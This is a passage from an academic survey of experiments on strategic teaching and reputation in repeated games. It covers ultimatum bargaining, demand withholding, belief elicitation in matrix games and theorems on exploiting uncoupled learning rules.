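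Responders who started with their record hidden from proposers set an average threshold of about 3. When the record became visible, the average jumped at once to more than 4, and proposers had to offer more. Responders who started with a visible record lowered their thresholds as soon as it was hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82% set higher thresholds when proposers could see their record, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant.

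A visible record puts the responder in the position of the incumbent in the chain-store game. Rejecting an offer of 3 costs the responder 3. If the rejection raises every later offer to 4, the responder gains overall only if more than three rounds remain, so a purely selfish teacher could reject such an offer in any of the first six of the ten rounds.

Responders were willing to give up almost 3 when they had nothing to gain, and the prospect of a reputation raised that amount by a little over 1. Most of their toughness was therefore not teaching, even when teaching was profitable. The immediate change in their behavior also counts against the idea that they rejected offers only because they misunderstood when a reputation matters. It would still fit a habit that people partly correct when they notice the situation.

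### Rejections that help other responders

Even if a responder's record is hidden from the next proposer, the current proposer still knows about the rejection. In *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002) also hid the rejection from the current proposer.

The experiment used a smaller version of the game, in which the proposer chooses between an equal split of 5 each and an unequal split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The responder can reject only the unequal split. In Bonn and Jerusalem, 192 subjects played eight rounds in fixed roles and never met the same person twice. In half of the sessions, proposers learned the reply immediately. In the other half, they saw a question mark instead and learned only their total earnings at the end.

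A responder has no private reason to teach in either version, since the proposer never makes them another offer. Responders as a group have one when proposers see the replies, because a rejected proposer may treat the next responder better. The table shows how often responders rejected unequal offers. The last-round figures are counted from the published record of every choice.

| | Rounds 1 to 4 | Rounds 5 to 8 | Last round |
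|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers saw the reply | 40% | 29% | 7 of 29 |
| Proposers did not see the reply | 24% | 21% | 6 of 27 |

Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir conclude that a steady share of rejections, a little over a fifth, reflects resistance to unfairness, and that the rest helped build a group reputation for toughness. They also considered whether the two versions differed because people enjoy punishing someone who knows about it. That enjoyment should last until the final round, but the difference did not.

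The evidence for a group reputation is weaker than the table suggests. Over all rounds, the difference between the versions has a one-tailed p-value of 0.09. Part of the decline in the first row also comes from a change in who received unequal offers. In sessions with tough responders, proposers made fewer unequal offers later on, so those sessions count for less in the later average. With each of the six sessions weighted equally, the rejection rate fell only from 43% to 38%.

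The early rounds don't fit teaching well either. A responder who wants to teach proposers should reject most often in round 1, when the most rounds remain. Responders whose replies were visible rejected 7 of 24 unequal offers (29%) in round 1 and about 45% in rounds 3 and 4. That looks more like growing irritation, although the numbers are small.

Proposers switched to the equal split 44% of the time after a rejection, compared with 11% after the responder accepted an unequal offer. A rejection therefore raised the next responder's expected earnings by about 1, a third of the difference between the 5 from an equal offer and the 2 from an unequal one. But proposers followed nearly half of their equal offers with an unequal one, so the total benefit to later responders was probably less than the 2 that a responder gave up by rejecting.

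As a group, responders earned the least when they taught half-heartedly, rejecting only a moderate share of unequal offers. A proposer who cares about average earnings is indifferent between the two offers when responders reject 37.5% of the unequal ones. Responders averaged 3.9 a round in the session where they rejected 80% of unequal offers, 2.5 in the session where they rejected the fewest, and only 2.0 in a session where they rejected 40%. Only the group that rejected 80% was tough enough to benefit.

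### Punishment or slow learning

Responders might reject low offers without meaning to teach or punish anyone. A responder who accepts 2 earns only 2 more than by rejecting, so a responder who learns from their own earnings will be slow to stop rejecting. A proposer earns either 8 or nothing from the unequal split and will learn much faster to avoid it. Offers could then settle near equality before responders have learned to accept low ones.

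Abbink, Bolton, Sadrieh and Tang (2001), in *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested this by varying what the proposer earned after a rejection. They used the same choice between 5 each and 8 to 2. A rejection gave the proposer nothing in half of the sessions and 10 in the other half, and only responders knew which version they were playing. Responders earned nothing from rejecting in either version, so those who learn only from their own earnings should reject equally often in both.

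The details are in Ishihara's replication, *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰* ("Adaptive learning and punishment in the ultimatum game"). The original experiment had 160 subjects, who played eight rounds with new partners. Responders rejected 19.6% of unequal offers when rejection punished the proposer and 5.9% when it rewarded them. In Ishihara's sessions at Japanese universities in 2002, the figures were 54.6% and 5.3%. The much higher first figure may not reflect a cultural difference, because the Japanese subjects received a fixed payment on top of their earnings and played on their own mobile phones.

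In both experiments, proposers learned from responders' decisions, making fewer unequal offers after rejections and more after acceptances. Responders showed no significant trend and mostly acted on tendencies they already had.

Proposers did not know whether a rejection had earned them 0 or 10, so a rejection would have taught them the same lesson in both versions. A responder who wanted only to teach should therefore have rejected equally often in both. On this reasoning, teaching and mistakes together account for at most about three in ten of the original experiment's rejections in the punishing version. The limit is less firm if some responders who wanted to teach were unwilling to give the proposer 10.

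### The same opponent every round

In all these games, the responder met a new proposer each time. The private return to teaching is much larger when the responder keeps facing the same proposer. A responder who turns down 2 once and gets 5 from then on gives up 2 and gains 3 in each later round. But the proposer can teach too, by repeating the low offer until the responder accepts it. Each rejection costs the proposer the 5 it would have kept from an equal split. Once the responder gives in, the proposer earns 3 more a round than it would from equal splits.

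Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, had subjects play the ultimatum game repeatedly against the same opponent. On average, they behaved more competitively and disagreed more often than in experiments with new partners. Looking at individual pairs, Slembeck found a significant number of "tough" players as well as the "fair" ones known from earlier experiments.

If rejections came only from a fixed dislike of unfair offers, playing the same partner repeatedly should not lead to more disagreements unless proposers also became greedier. Teaching fits the result better, particularly if both sides teach, since each then has a reason to hold out longer. However, we cannot infer from a rise in disagreements which player caused it, because it could come from proposers offering less or responders demanding more.

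### Buyers who refuse a good price

A seller who posts a price makes a similar take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a buyer can refuse a profitable purchase. Economists call such refusals demand withholding. In a market that lasts a known number of rounds, selfish buyers should never withhold demand, for the same reason that Selten's incumbent should never fight.

Engle-Warnick and Ruffle (2006), in *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power*, ran 30-round markets with one seller and either two or four buyers. Each buyer could use up to four units, worth 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05 above the competitive price, at which the seller's supply matches what buyers want. The seller's most profitable price was 0.20 above the competitive price. A buyer who paid it earned 0.15 on the first unit and nothing on the others, but would have earned 0.80 in total at the competitive price.

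Refusing to buy at the monopoly price therefore cost a buyer at most 0.15 and could gain them 0.65 in every later round if the price fell all the way. But every other buyer would get the lower price too. Each buyer also has less influence when there are more of them, since one of four can withdraw only a quarter of the seller's trade.

Prices were well below the monopoly level in both markets and lower with two buyers, sometimes falling below the competitive price. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle then repeated the experiment without telling the seller how many buyers there were. They concluded that prices were lower with two buyers mostly because sellers who knew they faced two buyers priced more cautiously, and less because two buyers withheld more. Sellers kept prices low to avoid losing half their sales, as first movers in the three-player contests may have held back for fear of an aggressive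 reply.

Buyers did withhold more in an earlier experiment with two sellers, *Some factors affecting demand withholding in posted-offer markets* (Ruffle, 2000). Withholding increased, and forced prices down further, when there were fewer buyers or when buyers received a smaller share of the gains from trade. In one comparison, two buyers withheld seven times as many units as four did. But each of the two could buy twice as much, so giving up a unit cost them less. When one of them stayed away, the sellers also had to compete for the other.

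When buyers get a smaller share of the gains, they lose less by refusing and the price is less fair, so that result fits both teaching and punishment. Another of Ruffle's results favours teaching. Telling subjects more about how unequal the gains were did not increase withholding, although it should have if buyers were reacting to unfair prices. Instead, it mildly helped the sellers to collude.

Withholding seems to work best when a few buyers give up little by refusing and the seller loses a lot. In experiments that Engle-Warnick and Ruffle review, prices came close to competitive levels when the seller's costs fell with each unit sold, because the units buyers refused were the most profitable ones. In a single session with five buyers and without these falling costs, nobody withheld anything in 11 rounds, and the price reached the monopoly level by round five.

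### Asking for two replies at once

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated the motives more directly by asking each later mover what they would do if the current round was the last and what they would do if it was not.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. If both cooperated, each earned 22, and if both defected, each earned 15. If only one defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator earned 10. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.6, and partners stayed together until it ended. Later movers gave four answers every round, one for each combination of the earlier mover's choice and whether the game would continue. The experimenters then carried out the answer that applied.

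A later mover who returns cooperation earns 22 instead of 33, giving up 11. If this keeps both players cooperating until the last round, the later mover gains 7 in each further round before the last. The expected number of such rounds is 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + ... = 1.5, so the expected gain is 10.5. Reuben and Suetens chose these numbers so that teaching would be slightly unprofitable if everyone were known to be selfish. It becomes profitable if at least 2.8% of earlier movers would cooperate even in the last round with a partner who had cooperated so far.

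The table shows the plans of the 30 later movers in the main treatment.

| Later mover's plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, except in the last round | 33% |
| Return cooperation in every round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Players who return cooperation only while more rounds remain are teaching by reward. They accounted for 57% of later movers' cooperative choices, compared with 17% for unconditional cooperators and 14% for players who returned cooperation even in the last round. Earlier movers responded to this teaching before the last round, cooperating 79% of the time after the later mover had cooperated and 28% of the time after a defection. Even so, teaching earned an expected 48.0 points, no more than the 48.1 from always defecting.

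These answers separate causes that a comparison of overall cooperation in early and late rounds would combine. Cooperation fell by 33 percentage points in the last round. Earlier movers, who presumably expected the later mover to defect, accounted for 19 of those points. Later movers whose cooperation had been strategic accounted for about 14, and later movers reacting to the extra defections accounted for less than 1. A 2009 version, *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation*, reports that the strategic part of the fall depends on how profitable cooperation is.

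The 57% share comes from a small sample and short games, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average. It also doesn't measure teaching by punishment, because in this game a later mover who answers defection with defection is playing its best response. Aggressive replies in contests, duopolies and ultimatum games lower the later mover's own payoff, so the strategic share could be quite different there.

### Five tests of a later mover's motives

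The experiments above, together with those in contests and duopolies, offer five ways to test whether a costly reply is teaching.

| Test | Result that points to teaching | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Show or hide the later mover's past replies | Harsher replies when future opponents can see them | People may like to look tough for its own sake |
| Fix partners or change them every round | More costly replies to the same investment with a fixed partner | Earlier movers also change their behaviour and may teach too |
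| Watch the last round | Costly replies stop when no later round remains | Mistakes continue, and earlier movers may behave differently near the end |
| Ask for one reply if the game continues and another if it ends | The same person gives the costly reply only if it continues | The question may draw attention to the end of the game |
| Change what the reply does to the opponent, without the opponent knowing | Replies stay the same | A teacher may also dislike rewarding a greedy opponent |

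Comparing fixed with random partners is the most common of these tests and one of the weakest. Reuben and Suetens point out that people who cooperate only to return kindness would cooperate less with strangers if they expected strangers to cooperate less. The difference would then look strategic even though no later mover had planned ahead. In a sequential game, the experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing replies to the same investment, because the later mover already knows what the other player did.

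Looking only at the last round can mislead because a teacher may stop rejecting offers earlier. In the example with the visible record, rejecting an offer of 3 no longer pays from round 7 on, so a fall in rejections from then on would fit teaching as well as a sudden drop in round 10 would. Rejections that continue through the last round don't rule out teaching in earlier rounds, because a responder can both dislike an unfair offer and see the use in rejecting it, as Fehr and Fischbacher's responders apparently did.

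Asking for both replies is the cleanest test because it holds the person, the round and the earlier mover's choice constant. The main risk is that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. Reuben and Suetens found no significant difference between their main treatment and two controls in which players chose more naturally, but they note that some other experimenters have found less punishment when subjects had to commit to replies in advance.

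None of the first four tests can tell reciprocity from spite, because neither motive depends on the future. To distinguish them, an experimenter also needs to see how the later mover replies to a low investment. The table compares replies to high and low investments in the contest for a prize of 144, where 32 is the best response to both 64 and 16.

| Later mover's motive | Reply to 64, more rounds to come | Reply to 64, last round | Reply to 16, last round |
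|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings, without teaching | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Own earnings, with teaching | More than 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Reciprocity or inequality aversion | More than 32 | More than 32 | 32 or less |
| Relative-payoff preference | More than 32 | More than 32 | More than 32 |

For example, a later mover who counts each unit the opponent earns as a loss of half a unit would answer 64 with about 54 and 16 with about 43, whether or not more rounds followed. The third row still combines reciprocity and inequality aversion. An experimenter could separate them by having a computer choose the 64, because the payoffs could still be unequal but the opponent would not have chosen to be unkind.

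## Repeated matrix games where teaching can be measured

In the bargaining experiments, researchers infer a player's motive from how replies change when the conditions change. Experimenters can also ask players, before each choice, what they expect the opponent to do. If a player then picks an option with a lower payoff than another option would give against the expected move, the experimenter can calculate how much the player knowingly gave up. Players move simultaneously in the games used for this, so neither is a later mover, but a player can still teach by repeating an option until the opponent adapts to it.

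### Comparing a choice with a belief

One such experiment, in Terracol and Vaksmann's *Dumbing down rational players* (2009), used a simplified duopoly with three options, which represent the outputs of a Stackelberg leader, a Cournot firm and a Stackelberg follower. The table labels them high, middle and low, although subjects saw only letters. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column: high | Column: middle | Column: low |
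|---|---|---|---|
| Row: high | 10, 20 | 35, 40 | 44, 46 |
| Row: middle | 22, 46 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |
| Row: low | 30, 60 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |

The game has three equilibria. In one, the row player leads by choosing high and the column player chooses low. In another, the column player leads. In the third, both choose middle. Each player earns the most by leading and the least by following, so each has a reason to teach the other to produce less.

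Before choosing, subjects stated how likely the opponent was to pick each option. A subject who gave probability b to the option the opponent then chose, and c and d to the other two, earned

8 − 4[(1 − b)² + c² + d²].

Being certain earns 8 if right and 0 if wrong. A subject who cares only about average earnings does best by reporting honestly.

Suppose a column player reports a 60% chance that the row player will choose high, 10% for middle and 30% for low. Choosing low would then earn the column player 48.4 on average, middle 44.8 and high 34.6. A column player who chooses high anyway gives up 13.8. If this persuades the row player to switch to low, the column player earns 60 a round instead of the 46 it would earn by following, and recovers the loss in one round. If the row player was certain to choose high, the column player gives up 26 and takes two rounds to recover it.

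### Who departed from their beliefs

The experiment had 76 subjects in Paris, who played 30 rounds in fixed roles. Forty kept the same partner, and the other 36 played each round with a partner drawn at random from nine people. Terracol and Vaksmann dropped three of the 20 fixed pairs, mainly because some subjects reported beliefs that made no sense.

Subjects failed to best respond to their own beliefs in 28% to 43% of rounds, depending on their role and matching. The most common departure was choosing high when low was the best response. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often this happened.

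| | Rounds in which low was the best response | Chose high anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Column players, same partner | 380 | 29% |
| Column players, new partners | 441 | 16% |
| Row players, same partner | 306 | 25% |
| Row players, new partners | 261 | 34% |

Column players behaved as teachers would. With new partners they had little to gain from teaching, so the 16% roughly measures mistakes and other motives. Teaching may explain the remaining 13 percentage points.

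Row players chose high more often with new partners, which teaching can't explain. Terracol and Vaksmann point out that row players had less to gain from leading, which earned them only 4 more than the middle equilibrium, compared with 8 for column players. But either player earned 14 more by leading than by following, so row players had a reason to teach whenever they would otherwise have followed.

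Inequality aversion may explain the row players' choices. A row player who expects the opponent to choose high can choose low and earn 30 to the opponent's 60, or choose high and earn 10 to the opponent's 20. Choosing high lowers the row player's payoff by 20 but narrows the gap from 30 to 10. For a column player in the same position, choosing high widens the gap from 2 to 10, so inequality aversion would not lead column players to do it.

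Teaching also requires players to realise that their choices affect the opponent's. Terracol and Vaksmann compared subjects' stated beliefs about the opponent's next choice with the beliefs that the opponent's past choices alone would suggest. Subjects with a fixed partner thought the opponent was 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to play the best response to their own last choice than those past choices suggested. Among subjects with changing partners, the difference was close to zero.

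The researchers then estimated how much future payoff subjects seemed to expect from each option. Column players with a fixed partner acted as if choosing high instead of middle would earn them 3.5 more in the next round, with the effect shrinking by 44% every round after that. With new partners, the effect started at only 0.6 but shrank by just 14% a round. Early in the game, the expected gains over all later rounds add up to about 8 with a fixed partner and 4.5 with new partners. If the model measured only teaching, the total with new partners should be much smaller, so more than half of the fixed-partner total may be something else.

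### What the column players gained

In the last five rounds, the row player usually led in six of the 17 fixed pairs and the column player in another six. Two pairs mostly chose middle, and three showed no settled pattern. Column players chose high against their own beliefs in 26% of all rounds in the pairs they came to lead, compared with 12% in the pairs the row player came to lead.

Keeping the same partner made little difference to how often players coordinated, but it changed who led. Fixed pairs reached one of the three equilibria in about 16 of 30 rounds on average, compared with about 15 for subjects with new partners. The column player led in 6.2 rounds with a fixed partner, up from 2.8 with new ones, and the row player led in 8.9, down from 11.9.

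It is unclear whether the column players gained more from teaching than they gave up. With a fixed partner, they chose high against their beliefs 2.6 more times on average than with new partners, giving up at most 26 each time, or 69 in total. They also led in 3.4 more rounds, which earned them about 48 more than following would have. They probably gave up less than 26 most of the time, so their total loss may be close to this gain.

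### A game with one equilibrium to teach

Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, chose games in which it was clearer what a teacher would want to teach. The subjects, 64 New York University undergraduates, played one game for 20 rounds with a fixed partner, then another for 20 rounds with a different partner. They also stated their beliefs every round. The table shows the payoffs for one of the games, as given in *Belief Formation* (Hyndman, Ehrblatt and colleagues, 2008).

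| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 51, 30 | 35, 43 | 93, 21 |
| Row 2 | 35, 21 | 25, 16 | 32, 94 |
| Row 3 | 68, 72 | 45, 69 | 13, 62 |

Players can find this game's equilibrium by ruling out options. Row 2 always earns less than Row 1. Once Row 2 is ruled out, Column 3 always earns less than Column 1. Once Column 3 is ruled out, Row 3 earns more than Row 1. The best response to Row 3 is Column 1, which gives an equilibrium with payoffs of 68 and 72. The other game also had only one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, but players couldn't find it by ruling out options.

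In this game, 17 of 32 pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there until the end, as did 16 of 32 in the other. When subjects departed from the best response to their beliefs in the first ten rounds, they chose their equilibrium option 62% of the time in this game and 46% in the other, compared with the roughly one third that random mistakes would produce. Both percentages fell in the last ten rounds, as we would expect if subjects were teaching.

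In the pairs that settled on the equilibrium of the first game, the player who settled first began choosing the equilibrium option for good in round 3.4 on average. That player's stated beliefs did not consistently justify the choice until round 7.3. The other player's choices and beliefs settled at almost the same time, in rounds 7.7 and 8.4. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that the early player was teaching and the other was learning. They acknowledge that selecting the player whose choices settled first makes such a gap more likely, but the gap grew when they excluded players who had settled in the first round.

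Many players also tried to teach and failed. In the pairs that never settled, 20 players had a total of 22 runs in which they chose their equilibrium option at least three times in a row. In 16 of those runs, that option was not a best response to the player's beliefs when the run began.

Successful teaching can benefit the learner more than the teacher. In one pair playing the other game, the column player, acting as teacher, chose the equilibrium option in seven of the first eight rounds while the row player did not, each time earning 59 instead of the 94 available from another option. From round 9 on, both chose the equilibrium, which gave the row player 58 and the column player 76. Over the 20 rounds, the column player averaged 68 and the row player 51. The game also has equilibria in which both players randomise, which give the column player 58 or 70 and the row player 41 or 37. The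 row player's average was higher than in either of these, but the column player's was higher than in only one.

### Slow learners

Hyndman and colleagues argue that teaching mostly failed because the learner's beliefs changed too slowly. They measured this speed with a number γ between 0 and 1, assuming that players predict an opponent's next choice from past choices and give each round γ times as much weight as the one after it. Players consider only the last round if γ is 0 and weight all rounds equally if it is 1.

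Suppose the row player in the game above has chosen Row 1 three times and then switches to Row 3 to teach the column player. The column player will prefer Column 1 to Column 2 only when at least 81% sure of seeing Row 3 again. A column player with a γ of 0.56, the average among learners in pairs that settled, will be that sure after three rounds of Row 3. One with a γ of 0.85, the average in pairs that never settled, will need seven. Failed attempts to teach lasted 5.6 rounds on average across both games, so many teachers would have given up before a learner this slow responded.

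The comparison is imperfect because the slow group contains both members of each failed pair, including the would-be teachers. Slowness in this sense also can't explain one failure that Hyndman and colleagues describe. A row player chose Row 3 in each of the first ten rounds, so for any γ the rule predicts that the column player will be certain of seeing Row 3 again. But the column player never stated beliefs that made Column 1 the best response.

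The payoffs suggest another reason for this failure. The column player chose Column 3 in six of the ten rounds. In each of those rounds, the row player, who was teaching, earned 13 when Row 1 would have earned 93, and the column player earned 62 instead of 72. The teacher lost 80 per round and the learner only 10, so the learner had little reason to change and may have expected the teacher to stop soon, which happened after round 10.

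A teacher also can't easily tell in advance how an opponent will learn. *Belief Formation* replayed old games to new subjects, who predicted the next move in each round. Although they saw the same choices, their beliefs often moved in different directions.

### The price of a lesson

*Learning and Sophistication* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) varied how much a player loses by teaching and how much they gain if it works. It used four games with two options, X and Y. Both choosing X and both choosing Y are equilibria, and both players earn more when they choose X. The games differ only in what the row player earns. A row player who chooses X while the opponent still chooses Y earns either 4 or 12 less than by choosing Y. Once both choose X, the row player earns either 8 or 28 more per round than when both choose Y.

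In all four games, X is the best response only if the opponent is at least 80% likely to choose X. Row players who best respond to the same beliefs should therefore behave the same way in each game. The table shows how fixed pairs played over 20 rounds, as Hyndman and colleagues report in *Convergence*.

| Row player's gain per round if the lesson works | Row player's cost of a lesson | Pairs that settled on X | Pairs that settled on Y |
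|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 53% | 18% |
| 28 | 12 | 38% | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 42% | 16% |
| 8 | 12 | 27% | 40% |

The pattern is what we would expect if people teach more when they give up less by teaching and gain more from it. But each game had only 15 to 19 pairs, and the difference between the first and last rows is nine pairs compared with four.

In these games, both players want to teach the same thing. In the simplified duopoly, each wants the other to choose low, and if both teach by choosing high, they earn 10 and 20. Only three of Terracol and Vaksmann's 17 fixed pairs had settled by round 20, and nine by round 30, under a stricter standard than theirs. None of the nine settled on the middle equilibrium, the natural compromise.

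Hyndman and colleagues also made teaching harder in their games by changing partners every round or by showing subjects only their own payoffs. Either change cut the frequency of equilibrium choices in the first ten rounds by roughly half or more. They then added 40 rounds without warning. In the last ten rounds, subjects with changing partners chose their equilibrium option 93% of the time in the game that players can solve by ruling out options, and 6% of the time in the other game. Players can therefore learn some equilibria easily without a teacher, but may need one for others.

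### Teaching toward an equilibrium or away from it

*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* distinguishes teaching that helps players reach an equilibrium from teaching that moves play away from it to the teacher's advantage. It cites Hyndman and colleagues' experiment as an example of the first and Terracol and Vaksmann's as an example of the second. But the column players in the simplified duopoly were pushing toward the equilibrium that paid them 60 and their partners 30, so teaching can help one player at the other's expense without leading away from equilibrium.

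A game designed by Dietmar Fehr, Dorothea Kübler and David Danz is a clearer example of teaching away from equilibrium. It has one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, but another pair of choices pays both players more. If the column player could commit to one choice, it would choose its part of that pair, because the row player's best response is to play the other part. The pair is not an equilibrium because the column player could earn even more in the current round by switching.

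Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that seven of 27 pairs settled on the equilibrium and six on an outcome that was better for both players. Those six pairs kept to it until the last round, when every column player switched to their own best response, so their earlier restraint looks like teaching by reward.

### Mistakes and misreported beliefs

A departure from the best response to stated beliefs is evidence of teaching only if the player chose deliberately and reported their beliefs accurately. Terracol and Vaksmann argue that the choices were deliberate because, when low was the best response, players who departed from it tended to choose high, which usually reduced their payoff more than middle would have. In these cases, column players with a fixed partner chose high 111 times and middle 59 times.

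However, column players with new partners showed the same preference, choosing high 71 times and middle 34 times. The clustering suggests that these choices were not random, but it doesn't show that they were meant to teach. The difference between the two groups is better evidence of teaching.

Terracol and Vaksmann also looked at whether costly high choices became rarer toward the end, as they should if players make them to teach. Their frequency fell more sharply with fixed partners than with new ones, but the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). It is not significant for column players alone (p = 0.45), who otherwise look most like teachers.

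Risk aversion could distort stated beliefs. Under the scoring rule, a subject who reports an equal chance for each option earns 5.3 whatever happens, so a risk-averse subject may report chances closer to equal than they believe. In the simplified duopoly, this can make an ordinary best response look like teaching. For example, high is the best response for a column player who believes there is an 85% chance that the row player will choose low, 10% for high and 5% for middle. If the player cautiously reports 60%, 25% and 15%, low appears to be the best response, and the experimenter counts the choice of high as a departure from it.

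This kind of hedging should also affect subjects with new partners, so comparing the two groups removes some of the problem, but not all of it. Players with a fixed partner may be more confident about what the partner will do, so hedging may distort their reports more. Hyndman and colleagues assume that subjects report their true beliefs, but acknowledge that other researchers have questioned this. In *Belief Formation*, the observers' predictions were right 54% to 78% of the time, where a right prediction gave the actual choice more than a one-in-three chance. Guessing would be right a third of the time. This shows that people can report useful beliefs under this payment rule, but the observers made no choices of their own.

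Asking players for their beliefs may also change how they play. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008), it did so in a repeated game where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, but only for the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal.

Hyndman and colleagues checked whether asking for beliefs changed play by running their two games with 40 subjects who stated none. In the game that players can solve by ruling out options, 65% of these pairs settled on the equilibrium, compared with 53% of pairs who stated beliefs. In the other game, 25% did, compared with 50% of pairs who stated beliefs. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, but the second is close (p = 0.07). Players also seemed to need a teacher most in that second game, so asking subjects to think about their opponents may have caused some of the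 teaching measured there.

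## Earlier movers that learn by a fixed rule

Players who tried to teach in the matrix games had to guess how their opponents learned, and many gave up before a slow learner responded. A later mover who knows the earlier mover's learning rule can work out the payoff from teaching beforehand.

### Acting as though the prize were larger

Suppose that the earlier mover in the contest for a prize of 144 keeps adjusting its investment in whichever direction earns it more. The later mover replies to every investment x as though the prize were worth k times its true value. With a prize of 144k, the best-response formula becomes

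y = 12√(kx) − x.

The earlier mover still competes for the real prize. The two investments add up to 12√(kx), so it earns

144x / (12√(kx)) − x = 12√(x/k) − x.

The earlier mover's payoff has a single peak at x = 36/k, so an earlier mover who keeps adjusting will end up there. The later mover replies with 72 − 36/k, so total investment is 72 for any k. That is half the prize, so each player gets back twice what it invested. The earlier mover therefore earns 36/k and the later mover 72 − 36/k. With k = 2, they earn 18 and 54, compared with 36 each in equilibrium.

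A truly spiteful player replies in the same way, and a k of 2 matches one who cares only about the difference in earnings. A player who enjoyed winning as much as the prize would also reply like this. The earlier mover can't tell these players apart by trying more investments, because they all reply the same way to each one.

Pretending to be spiteful still lowers the later mover's payoff after the earlier mover has cut its investment to 18. The best response to 18 is about 33, which would earn the later mover 60, whereas keeping up the pretence by investing 54 earns it 54. In a last round that both players know about, a pretender should switch to about 33, while a spiteful player would still invest 54. The earlier mover also has only a weak incentive to learn to invest less, since with k = 2 it earns 15 by investing 36 and 18 by investing 18.

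Raising k further brings the later mover's earnings closer to 72 but never above it. The harsh rule, which could earn a patient later mover 143, does better because it punishes only the investments the later mover wants to prevent, while a player who feigns a preference also has to overreact to small investments.

### Rules that nobody would want to keep

An earlier mover might look for a learning rule that nobody can exploit, but a theorem in Burkhard Schipper's *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* limits the options. It concerns uncoupled rules, which use a player's own payoffs and the opponent's past choices but not the opponent's payoffs. Some of these rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one without randomising. Schipper shows that if one player uses such a rule, the other earns more by teaching that player than by using the rule too.

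The proof needs only a small duopoly in which both firms choose simultaneously. The row player can produce the Cournot output or the larger output of a Stackelberg leader. The column player can produce the Cournot output or the smaller output of a follower.

| | Column: follower's output | Column: Cournot output |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Cournot output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Row: leader's output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

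The row player earns more from the Cournot output whatever the column player does, so in the only equilibrium both choose it and earn 13. If the row player's payoffs from the leader's output rise to 17 and 14 and all other payoffs stay the same, the leader's output becomes the row player's better choice. The column player's best response is then the follower's output, so the row player earns 17 and the column player earns 7.

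The column player's rule must find the equilibrium in both games, but the column player can tell which game it is in only from the row player's choices. If the row player behaves in the first game as it would in the second, the column player ends up choosing the follower's output. The row player then earns 15 instead of 13, and the column player earns 7.

Under one uncoupled rule, from Hart and Mas-Colell, a player repeats its choice if neither player changed its choice between the last two rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise it picks at random. Suppose both players have settled on the Cournot output and the row player switches permanently to the leader's output. It earns 9 in the first round. The column player then picks at random until it has chosen the follower's output twice in a row, which takes six rounds on average. The row player averages 12 a round during that time,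 so it loses about 10 in total before the column player settles, and it gains 2 in every round afterwards.

Averaged over all two-player games that have an equilibrium without randomising, a teacher facing an uncoupled rule of this kind can secure at least what a Stackelberg leader would earn, which is strictly more than it would earn by using the rule too. This guarantee resembles the reputation bounds for patient players, but it holds because the rule doesn't depend on the teacher's payoffs, whereas those bounds rely on the opponent's uncertainty about the teacher's type. It also requires patience, since Schipper proves the result for long-run average payoffs and for discount factors close to 1.

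The teacher doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs in advance. If the opponent's rule depends only on a limited number of past rounds and stays the same over time, a teacher with a longer memory can act as if it had each possible set of preferences in turn, observe how the opponent responds, and then settle on the pretence that earns it the most.

The theorem does not cover rules that use the opponent's payoffs. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for example, calculates an equilibrium from both players' payoffs and ignores what the opponent does, so no opponent can teach it. An earlier mover who works backwards and always invests 36 in the contest cannot be taught either. Against a later mover who really is spiteful, though, always investing 36 would lower the earlier mover's payoff by 3 a round when k is 2.

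Two classes of games are also exceptions. In the first, players can solve the game by each ruling out any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In the second, one outcome is best for both players, so neither can gain by leading the opponent elsewhere. Schipper calls such games "strategically trivial". Both exceptions fail if the rule also has to work in a wider range of games.

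In the small duopoly, the row player's best teaching strategy is to act as though it wanted only to lower the column player's payoff. Feigned spite is therefore profitable in the duopoly as well as in the contest. But Schipper's players move at the same time. A later mover has more to gain because it can teach the earlier mover how it will reply to each possible move.

### One rational player among many learners

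When partners change in a large population, teaching usually benefits strangers. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) found cases where it can benefit the teacher too. Players in a large population learn by a version of fictitious play, in which each best responds to the average of what its own past opponents have done. Ellison adds one rational player. That player's choices change how its partners behave, the partners then influence others, and the effect can spread to people the rational player meets later.

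According to Schipper's summary, one rational player can steer such a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium of a coordination game with two options. The risk-dominant option is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to pick either. It should spread easily, because a learner will switch to it after seeing it in less than half of past encounters. In another of Ellison's examples, with three options, teaching may work better in a larger population.

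This contagion depends on learners passing the lesson on. That doesn't happen in a contest with fixed roles, because an earlier mover who has learned to invest less doesn't teach other later movers to reply harshly.

### Followers who mislead a learning leader

Computer scientists have studied feigned preferences in games where a leader tries to learn a follower's payoffs. The leader commits to a strategy, often a set of probabilities, and the follower sees it before choosing. If the follower responds honestly, the leader can try several strategies, learn the follower's payoffs from the responses, and then choose the strategy that is best for the leader.

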